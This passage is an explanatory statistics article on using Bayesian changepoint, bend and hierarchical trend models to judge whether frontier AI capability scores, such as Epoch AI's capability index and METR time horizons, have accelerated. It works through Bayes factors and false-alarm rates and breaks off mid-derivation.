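# Bayesian changepoint and hierarchical trend models for AI capability data

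## Frontier capability scores and the question asked of them

A changepoint model describes a time series whose trend may change at some date, in level, slope, or both. A hierarchical trend model estimates several related trends together, so that data on each also improve the estimates of the others. Bayesian versions of both models produce probabilities, such as a 70% probability that a trend became steeper at some point in the past two years. Such probabilities are useful to people who want to know whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, because the scores they might use to judge this form short, noisy series.

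The question is how probable it is, given a dozen or so record scores, that AI capabilities are now growing faster than before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts growth on its index at 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" AI models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) came out in September 2024, against 6 a year for AI models without that feature. Extending both rates for two years gives forecasts 16 points apart, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI model of June 2024, and o3, the best of April 2025. The faster rate is estimated from only 13 data points and the slower one from 10.

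Here, an "AI model" is a system such as GPT-5, and a "statistical model" is a set of equations fitted to data. The distinction matters because the AI models' scores themselves come from a statistical model.

### From benchmark results to one number

No single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) lasts long enough to measure three years of progress. AI models that are much too weak for it all score near 0%, those that have outgrown it all score near 100%, and it separates only the ones in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks together. Their statistical model gives each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, gives each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predicts the score from the three:

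$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises from there as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the same difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. An AI model with a capability of 150 therefore has a predicted score of $\sigma(0.21\times4.6)$, or 72%, on ARC-AGI and $\sigma(0.08\times4.6)$, or 59%, on WeirdML.

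The stitching relies on overlapping results. Suppose one AI model has results only on benchmarks A and B, and another only on C and D. A third with results on both B and C links them, because we can use its scores to compare the difficulty of those two benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, after dropping AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

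That still leaves the scale loose. Add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, and no prediction changes. Halve them all and double the slopes, and again nothing changes. The 2025 paper pinned the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is the same approach with continuously updated data, pins it to two AI models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

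$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\times\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In the paper, those two had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on its scale is about 24 ECI points. The paper's estimate of frontier growth, 0.55 units a year, is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

A score of 150 means nothing alone, as Epoch AI warns, but differences between scores and relative changes of slope are meaningful. The equation can be rearranged as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, where $p$ is the expected score, so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. Ten ECI points multiply the odds on ARC-AGI by about 8 and on WeirdML by about 2. This scale is reasonable, but it is a choice, and every claim of acceleration depends on it. The same results could lie on a straight line if the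 scale stretched the low end and squeezed the high end. The fit does not use release dates, however, so it does not build steady growth or a speed-up into the scores.

Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that giving each AI model a single number is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a visual one. The scores also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly double weight without adding any information about the models.

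### Time horizons and the logarithm

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a different unit: human working time. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software and research, and time skilled professionals on them. They run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of task length $\ell$:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log \ell)\big)$$

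Here $\beta$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the AI model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours. METR has had to correct people who misread the horizon as the time an AI model can work unattended, a common mistake. The AI model usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty.

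Analysts take the logarithm of the horizon before they fit a trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and METR reports a long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months. On a linear axis this steady pace looks like acceleration, because going from 1 hour to 2 adds one hour while going from 8 to 16 adds eight in the same time. On a log axis every doubling covers the same distance, so steady progress is a straight line and "faster than before" means that the doubling time has shortened. Logarithms also make the errors more symmetrical. METR describes an error of a factor of two in either direction as historically typical, and in minutes the upward error is larger than the downward one.

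Taking the logarithm of time horizon also makes its relationship with capability roughly linear. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to log time horizon on about 60% of the AI models they shared with METR's data, kept the rest for checking, and got an $R^2$ of 0.85. Their line implies that time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was 5 points per doubling.

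### The frontier series

The frontier series includes only records, meaning AI models that scored higher than every model released before them, so most models are excluded. The 18 records below come from Epoch AI's table as it stood on 1 September 2026, and every later worked example uses them. The table lists reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and these 18 are the overall records after merging the two lists.

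| AI model | Release date | Years since first record | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0.00 | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 0.96 | 126.51 | 122.14–128.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 1.07 | 127.61 | 123.00–128.84 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1.17 | 128.80 | 124.17–130.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 1.27 | 130.00 | fixed |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 1.50 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 |
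| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 1.76 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 2.05 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 2.09 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 2.24 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 2.40 | 150.00 | fixed |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 2.57 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 2.68 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 2.75 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 |
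| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 2.90 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 2.98 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 3.11 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 3.24 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |

The intervals come from refitting the index to 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale. Every other interval describes a position relative to those two, so the errors are not independent. If the estimated distance between these two models is slightly wrong, all the scores from 2026 move together.

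The records are few and unevenly spaced, with gaps ranging from 16 to 352 days and a median of 49. Only one falls in 2023, and the next four all fall between the end of February and late June 2024. Any estimate of the pace of progress before reasoning models therefore depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has the widest interval in the table. A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 3.0 points a year, but the slope would be 7.3 points a year if GPT-4 were at the bottom of its interval, and there would be no growth if it were at the top. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether progress later sped up.

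The gains are also small compared with the noise. The median record beat the previous one by about 2 points, while a typical interval extends 2 or 3 points on either side of the estimate. GPT-5 Pro entered the series with a score 0.29 points above GPT-5's.

Scores in a frontier series tend to be too high because of how they are selected. Each score is an AI model's true capability plus some error, and a model with a lucky error is more likely to set a record than an equally capable one with an unlucky error. A constant excess would not affect the slope, but the excess grows with the number of contenders. Suppose the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to a 90% interval about 5 points wide. The luckiest of three equally capable models then scores 1.3 points too high on average, and the luckiest of ten scores 2.3 points too high. Growth from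 three serious contenders to ten would therefore add about a point to the record without any progress in capability. The increase would be smaller if the models shared some of their errors, which is likely because they mostly face the same benchmarks.

A change in release schedule can also look like faster progress. Suppose developers' best internal system improves by a steady 12 points a year. The best public model lags the internal one by 3 points on average if they release every six months, and by half a point if they release every month. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases therefore raises the average public level by 2.5 points, and a chart of the best public model would show a temporary acceleration even though internal progress stayed steady.

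### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series in four ways to test whether its conclusions depend on the preparation. The first, the record-on-release series in the table, keeps small and cheap AI models from lowering the trend but introduces the selection effect just described.

The second, named releases, includes the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. Choosing models by name, regardless of score, removes most of the selection for lucky scores. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.97 in November 2025, three points below the record, would presumably be included. Deciding which releases are mainline still requires judgment.

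The daily maximum is the best score achieved up to each day. It gives every month the same weight, however many releases the month contained, and keeps periods without a new record visible. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, 84 days had passed since Claude Fable 5 without a new record, and the list of 18 points does not show that gap. But the scheduling effect also affects the daily maximum, because its steps lag behind whatever happens between releases.

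Daily interpolation draws a straight line from each record score to the next. On 1 August 2024, halfway between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, the daily maximum was 130.00 and the interpolated score was 133.32. Epoch AI says it interpolates because more frequent releases would otherwise automatically look like faster progress. The drawback is that the series contains scores no public AI model had.

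Both daily versions turn 18 measurements into 1,184 rows. Treating those rows as independent observations would make the error bars about eight times too narrow and lead to far too much confidence about whether the trend had changed. Epoch's broad conclusions held under all four preparations, which suggests that they don't depend on the choice of points. However, all four use the same underlying scores and so share the same errors.

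The index is one joint fit, so a new benchmark result for one AI model can shift the scores of others whose own data have not changed, as Epoch AI notes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 159 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In the September table, their scores are 161.59 and 162.48. Revisions of that size are as large as a typical gain between records, so adding a new score to an old table can create a false jump.

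### Prior, likelihood and Bayes factor

Getting from 18 points to a probability requires Bayes's rule. The prior is the probability one gives to a claim before looking at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data (or the probability density, for continuous scores) if particular parameter values were true, for instance growth of exactly 6 points a year until September 2024 and exactly 14 afterwards. The posterior is the probability after taking the data into account, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

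Epoch AI now computes the ECI itself this way, with the same S-curve as before. The prior on each capability is flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale. The likelihood is a beta distribution, which suits scores because it covers the range from 0 to 1. The published index value is the average of the posterior, and the 90% interval runs from the posterior's 5th percentile to its 95th. The intervals in the September table came from the older bootstrap method.

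Asking whether growth has changed takes one further step, because "the trend changed" does not name a single set of parameter values. It covers many dates and many new slopes. The marginal likelihood of a statistical model $M$ averages the likelihood over all of them, weighted by the prior:

$$p(y\mid M)=\int p(y\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

where $y$ is the data and $\theta$ the parameters. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and it is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds:

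$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{Bayes factor}\times\text{prior odds}$$

In an invented example, an analyst thinks a change of pace is unlikely and gives it prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The data have a marginal likelihood of 0.02 under the statistical model with a constant slope. The model with a change allows three new slopes, all equally likely beforehand. The data have likelihoods of 0.40, 0.08 and practically zero under these slopes, which average to a marginal likelihood of 0.16. The Bayes factor is therefore 8 in favour of a change. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

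Analysts can reach different odds from the same data without making an arithmetic error. A colleague who started from odds of 1 to 20 and used the same Bayes factor would finish at 2 to 5, or 29%. Another might keep the original odds of 1 to 4 but allow six new slopes, with the extra three fitting no better than the worst of the first three. The average would then drop to 0.08 and the Bayes factor to 4, giving even odds.

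## Jumps, bends and gradual acceleration

Before estimating the probability that the trend changed, an analyst has to specify what form the change would take. Let $y$ be the score (ECI points, or the logarithm of the time horizon), $t$ the date in years and $c$ the changepoint. Steady progress is a straight line, $y=a+bt$, with a growth rate of $b$.

A jump adds a one-off gain of size $J$:

$$y=a+bt+J\cdot\mathbf{1}[t\ge c]$$

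The bracket equals 1 from date $c$ onwards and 0 before it. The growth rate is the same before and after $c$, so the frontier jumps $J/b$ years ahead of its old trend and stays that far ahead.

A bend changes the slope and leaves no gap:

$$y=a+bt+d\cdot\max(0,\,t-c)$$

The last term is zero until $c$ and then grows, so the growth rate changes from $b$ to $b+d$ at $c$. The lead over the old trend is $d\,(t-c)$, which grows every year.

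Two unconnected lines allow a jump and a change of slope together:

$$y=a_1+b_1t\quad(t<c),\qquad y=a_2+b_2t\quad(t\ge c)$$

Gradual acceleration has no changepoint at all. Its simplest form is the quadratic $y=a+bt+qt^2$, whose growth rate rises by $2q$ every year.

### Five shapes, one set of records

The next table shows each shape fitted to the 18 records from Epoch AI's September table. The fits are new calculations, not published by Epoch AI. Each one minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the scores, and the last column gives that sum. The changepoints are set in advance at 9 April 2024 for the bend and at 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, for the jump and the two lines.

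| Shape | Growth rate, March 2023 (points a year) | Growth rate, June 2026 (points a year) | Jump (points) | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.6 | 13.6 | none | 167 |
| Jump | 11.4 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 133 |
| Quadratic | 4.6 | 20.9 | none | 89 |
| Bend | 2.1 | 16.0 | none | 34 |
| Two unconnected lines | 2.3 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 19 |

The last three shapes all show growth speeding up, but they imply different current rates. Extended a year past Claude Fable 5, the two lines give a gain of 14 points, the bend 16 and the quadratic 23. Much of the difference comes from the large gains that arrived with o1-mini and o1. With two lines, 8 points are a one-off gain that a forecaster has no reason to expect again next year. A bend cannot represent a one-off gain, so those 8 points make its slope steeper.

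The choice of shape therefore depends on the question. Measuring how far the frontier has moved ahead of its 2023 course requires both the jump and the change of slope, while forecasting 2027 requires only the latest slope. Residual error is not enough to choose between two separate lines and a bend, because the two lines have one more parameter and will usually fit better for that reason alone.

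The two lines in the table split the records by date. Epoch AI's rates of 6 and 14 points a year come from splitting them into non-reasoning and reasoning AI models. Its non-reasoning line continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after o1-mini. The later non-reasoning AI models improved quickly, so that line rises at 6 points a year, compared with 2.3 for the earlier line in the table. Including them also reduces the jump on 12 September 2024 to 4.7 points, compared with 8.1 in the table.

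### A start date is a changepoint

Many published growth rates contain a changepoint that nobody has estimated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated time horizons on a larger set of tasks, gave three doubling times:

| Data used | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full series, from 2019 | 196.5 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 4.1 |

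Fitting a line only to AI models released since 2024 is the same as fitting two unconnected lines with a changepoint on 1 January 2024 and discarding the first. The analyst picks that date, usually because it is the start of a year, and the procedure doesn't test whether anything changed then.

The doubling time gets shorter as the start date gets later, which would happen only by chance if the growth rate were constant. Three start dates are too few to distinguish a bend in early 2024 from gradual acceleration. A bend would produce this pattern, but so would a curve that steepens throughout, because each later start date gives a faster average growth rate.

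The choice has large consequences for forecasts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), forecast when AI could complete software tasks lasting a working month (167 hours). The 2019–2025 trend gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, while the 2024–2025 trend gave early 2027. But there was little data to support the faster rate at the time. METR's first note of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six data points, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

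*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends two trend lines, one fitted to data from 2019 onward and the other to data from 2023 onward. It resamples the AI models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for each line. The paper notes that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The ranges also treat each start date as given, so they leave out uncertainty about whether and when the trend changed.

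METR's estimated growth rates also changed when it changed its tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, partly because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The full-series figure combines old and new estimates because METR could not re-run the oldest AI models.

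A later correction had a small effect in the opposite direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a mistake in the fitting had inflated recent horizons by more than early ones, and that fixing it lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling. If the correction grew steadily from nothing in early 2024 to 20% at the end of 2025, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 92 days. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, using METR's later results file with data to April 2026, reports doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, so the estimate still depends on the start date.

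### When the published fits say it happened

Instead of picking the date of a bend in advance, one can estimate it from the data. Ho and colleagues fitted a bend to their frontier series and found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. At about 24 ECI points to the unit, that is roughly 8 and then 16 points a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the factor of two they had set for declaring an acceleration.

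Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI itself, using data from December 2021 to December 2025 with 17 record points. It fitted a bend at each of 5,000 candidate dates and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Growth rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. An earlier version of the fit, which joined the two pieces less efficiently, gave 9 April. The close match with Ho and colleagues suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is not independent evidence, because both analyses use largely the same benchmark results.

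To gauge the uncertainty in these estimates, Epoch AI randomly resampled its dataset many times, each time identifying the new record points and refitting the bend to them. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The break date was much less certain, with an interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. A separate test compared the bend with a single line on 2,000 random resamples of the record points alone. The bend did better in about 80% of them on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters. For the original records, Epoch converts that score into a Bayes factor of 5.7. The analysis did not compare the bend with a smooth curve, so it is stronger evidence that progress became faster than that it changed suddenly in April.

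The records near the break have since changed. In the table for that analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro appears once, dated 24 May 2024, with a record score of 132.32. The September 2026 table lists two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.17 and one from 24 September 2024 with 132.69. The high score now belongs to the version released four months later, and the May version is no longer a record.

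METR's data give a less settled date. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. An informal online reanalysis found a bend about half a year earlier. Its author removed a random fifth of the record points, refitted the bend, and repeated this a few thousand times:

| Percentile of refits | Break date |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 |
| 25th | 2024.14 |
| 50th | 2024.31 |
| 75th | 2024.35 |
| 95th | 2024.36 |

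In half the refits, the estimated break date fell between late February and early May 2024, a tighter cluster than one sceptical commenter had predicted. The early tail is long, however, reaching back to the start of 2023. The spread also understates the uncertainty, because each refit shares most of its points with the others. For a well-behaved estimate such as an average, removing a fifth of the data at a time gives a spread about half as wide as the true standard error. A break date is less well behaved, so a factor of two is only a rough guide.

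Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, fitted a bend inside a larger statistical model that also allows for errors in the human task times. The bend was again in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep. When he weighted the bend and the straight line by how well each predicted, the bend got 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Gradual acceleration also fits these data well. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a forum post, found that a quadratic fitted to the logarithm of the horizon did much better than a straight line.

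Several of these dates come before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models could still have caused the speed-up, because fitting a bend can date a jump too early. Suppose the truth is the last row of the first table: slow growth until September 2024, then an 8-point jump and a steeper line. Extended backwards, the steep line meets the slow one in early January 2024, eight months before anything changed. A bend's two lines have to meet, so it can fit a jump only by starting to climb early. We would expect a break date in spring 2024 from either a real break that spring or a jump in September.

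*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons may be a shared artefact of measurement, because people build benchmarks in response to the AI models of the day. If so, counting the two series as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence for an acceleration.

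### How much rests on GPT-4

The bend model in the first table is an ordinary regression, because the date of the bend is fixed at 9 April 2024. Its three unknowns are the level at that date, the slope before it and the slope after it. The fitted slopes are 2.1 points a year before and 16.0 after, a change of 13.9 with a standard error of 1.8. This appears to be very strong evidence of a bend, since the change is more than seven standard errors from zero.

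However, only two of the 18 records came before the bend, GPT-4 by 392 days and Claude 3 Opus by 40 days. Without GPT-4, the early slope depends on Claude 3 Opus alone. The slopes before and after the bend become 19.7 and 15.8 points a year, so the estimated change is now a slowdown of 3.9 points a year, and its standard error rises from 1.8 to about 15. The remaining 17 records therefore provide almost no evidence about whether growth changed in April 2024.

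This happens because the same error in a score changes the slope more over a shorter time. The scores scatter around the fitted line by about 1.5 points. An error of that size shifts the slope by about 1.4 points a year over GPT-4's 1.07 years, and by about 14 points a year over Claude 3 Opus's 0.11 years.

A data point's leverage is how much its fitted value changes when its observed value changes by one unit. Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.17 in a fit with 18 data points and three unknowns. GPT-4's leverage is 0.99, so if its score were one point higher, the fitted line at March 2023 would be 0.99 points higher. The early slope would be 0.94 points a year lower.

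The wide interval around GPT-4's score therefore goes almost undiluted into the answer:

| GPT-4's score | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.78 (low end) | 7.2 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| 126.19 (estimate) | 2.1 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| 130.06 (high end) | −1.5 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| Left out | 19.7 | 15.8 | −3.9 |

The early slope changes by almost nine points a year across the interval, while the slope after the bend hardly changes because 15 later records constrain it. The regression's standard error of 1.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, because the regression assumes that every score is equally precise. GPT-4's interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, nearly twice the scatter of the records as a whole. Allowing for that in the same fit raises the standard error of the change to about 2.9.

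Even so, measurement error in GPT-4's score could not plausibly remove the bend. For the two slopes to match, the score would have to be about 111.6, nine points below the bottom of its interval. A more serious problem is that one AI model may not represent the trend before 2024. In Epoch AI's longer table, the frontier rose 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then only 0.8 points in the next 50 weeks, up to Claude 3 Opus. A series that begins with GPT-4 therefore includes the slow period after the jump but not the jump itself.

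Epoch's longer series includes the climb, which is largely why its early slope is 8.3 rather than 2.1. The estimated change in this series is 7.1 points a year, about half of the 13.9. Its scores before 2023 are very uncertain (GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122), and three of its four records before GPT-4 date from the same two months. But its estimate does not depend on a single point, so it is the better guide to the size of the change.

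### Eight curves on four metrics

Fitting past data well is a weak test, since a flexible enough curve can fit any noise. In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI tested how well curves predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML.

The eight candidates began with a single straight line. The second was a "reasoning split", with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models. The third was a piecewise line that could have one break or none. The other five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates:

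- a log-augmented line, $y=a+t(b+k\ln t)$
- a quadratic
- a power law, $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$
- an exponential, $y=a+be^{kt}$
- a hyperbola, $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$, which shoots up to infinity at date $t_0$

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, compared the predictions with all later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch chose before looking at the results. Six months is long enough to count as forecasting and short enough for a few years of data to provide several tests.

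Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models predicted best on three of the four metrics. The reasoning line started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast, so the pattern combined a jump with a steeper slope. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The top-ranked curves had similar scores. Epoch AI tested the ranking by leaving out one observation at a time (or a tenth of the series, for daily data) and counting how often another curve scored better than the original winner. Some of the steepening curves were competitive on every metric, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence against a single straight line for those three metrics is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Similarly, three quite different shapes all fit the 18 records clearly better than a straight line.

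The winning curve also had the advantage that its shape was chosen with hindsight. The ECI test begins in June 2024, before any reasoning AI model had come out, so nobody could have proposed splitting the data that way then. The expanding window hides later scores from the fit, which protects against overfitting the slopes but doesn't remove this advantage.

The WeirdML result has two possible explanations. The benchmark gives AI models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits, so progress on WeirdML may really not have sped up. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little statistical power to detect a break. Epoch AI fitted each metric separately, without partial pooling, so data from the other metrics did not inform the WeirdML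 estimate.

The three metrics that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score). Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A high probability of a bend in the ECI applies to a set of benchmarks that leans towards the work where one would expect the largest gains.

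### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also tested their break-finding method on simulated data with a known break. They simulated AI models whose capabilities grew linearly until a chosen date and then sped up, gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and reconstructed the capability series from the scores alone. They then fitted a trend with one bend, estimating its date from the data, and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

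The method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months when noise was moderate and every AI model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a doubling.

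Those results come from simulations with 40 to 120 AI models a year, more than the average of about 37 a year in Epoch's historical series, which covers 149 AI models over four years.

The larger problem was false alarms. When the simulated trend never changed, the method still raised a flag 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Letting the model choose the break date probably contributes to this. It picks the date at which a change in slope most improves the fit, and if that date is near the end of the series, a few scores that are high by chance can make the final segment steep.

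Bayes's rule turns the false-alarm rate into a limit on what a flag can tell anyone. A flag multiplies the odds of an acceleration by

$$\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{acceleration})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{no acceleration})}$$

The top of the fraction is at most 1, which it reaches if the method never misses a real acceleration. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38 at the bottom, the fraction is therefore at most about 2.6. An analyst who began at odds of 1 to 4, a 20% probability, would reach 40% at most. The limit is about 7 at the best false-alarm rate in the simulations and below 2 at the worst.

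Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for a closer look. They call it "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that methods from time-series analysis and sequential testing might be more reliable. A flag also discards most of the information in the fit, because slope ratios of 2.1 and 5 both count as one flag. A marginal likelihood uses the scores themselves, and it penalizes the bend model's flexibility by averaging the likelihood over all the dates and slopes the bend could have had.

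## Three different probabilities of acceleration

A statement such as "there is a 97% chance that progress sped up" can refer to any of three quantities:

- The **direction probability** is the probability that the later slope is higher than the earlier one, given that the trend bent.
- The **bend probability** is the probability that the trend bent at all.
- The **rate probability** is the probability that the current growth rate exceeds a stated value, such as 15 ECI points a year.

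The direction probability is the easiest to calculate, since any regression with a bend supplies it. It is also the easiest to misread, because a high value is only weak evidence that the trend bent. A model with a bend treats the slope change as a continuous quantity, so it gives a change of exactly zero no probability and divides the full 100% between speed-ups and slowdowns. Even when the true trend is straight, noise makes the estimated change positive or negative, and one time in ten the probability of a speed-up or of a slowdown exceeds 95%.

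The rate probability can be high even if the trend has no bend. If the frontier has grown by a steady 14 points a year, the current rate almost certainly exceeds 12, although growth hasn't accelerated.

### Did the frontier speed up again in October 2025?

The 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 are a good test case because they include GPT-5 Pro, which came out on 7 October 2025, and METR has since used October 2025 as the dividing line in a claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Starting at o1-mini also leaves out the GPT-4 score that dominated the fit to all 18 records. The fits below are again new calculations from Epoch AI's September table.

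| Shape | Growth rate before 7 October 2025 (points a year) | Growth rate after | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Bend on 7 October 2025 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |

The estimated slope change is 4.5 points a year with a standard error of 2.24, which puts it 2.0 standard errors above zero. Under a normal distribution, the direction probability is therefore 0.98. A t-distribution lowers it to 0.96 by allowing for the fact that the scatter is estimated from the same 13 scores. Someone could honestly report that, given a bend in October, it was almost certainly a speed-up.

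The bend probability needs a comparison with the straight line, which means calculating a Bayes factor.

### The Bayes factor for a bend at a known date

Let $d$ be the true slope change, $\hat d$ the estimate, $s$ its standard error and $z=\hat d/s$. Given a bend, $d$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $w$, the prior scale, so a slowdown is as likely as a speed-up before we see the scores. Suppose that both statistical models have the same flat prior on the level and the early slope, and that the scatter of the scores is known. Then $\hat d$ contains all the information in the scores about the bend.

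Without a bend, $\hat d$ is pure error, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. With a bend, it is the true change plus error, and the variances add to $w^2+s^2$. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at the value of $\hat d$ that actually occurred:

$$B=\frac{(w^2+s^2)^{-1/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\hat d^2}{2(w^2+s^2)}\right)}{s^{-1}\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\hat d^2}{2s^2}\right)}$$

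Collecting terms gives

$$B=\left(1+\frac{w^2}{s^2}\right)^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{w^2}{w^2+s^2}\right)$$

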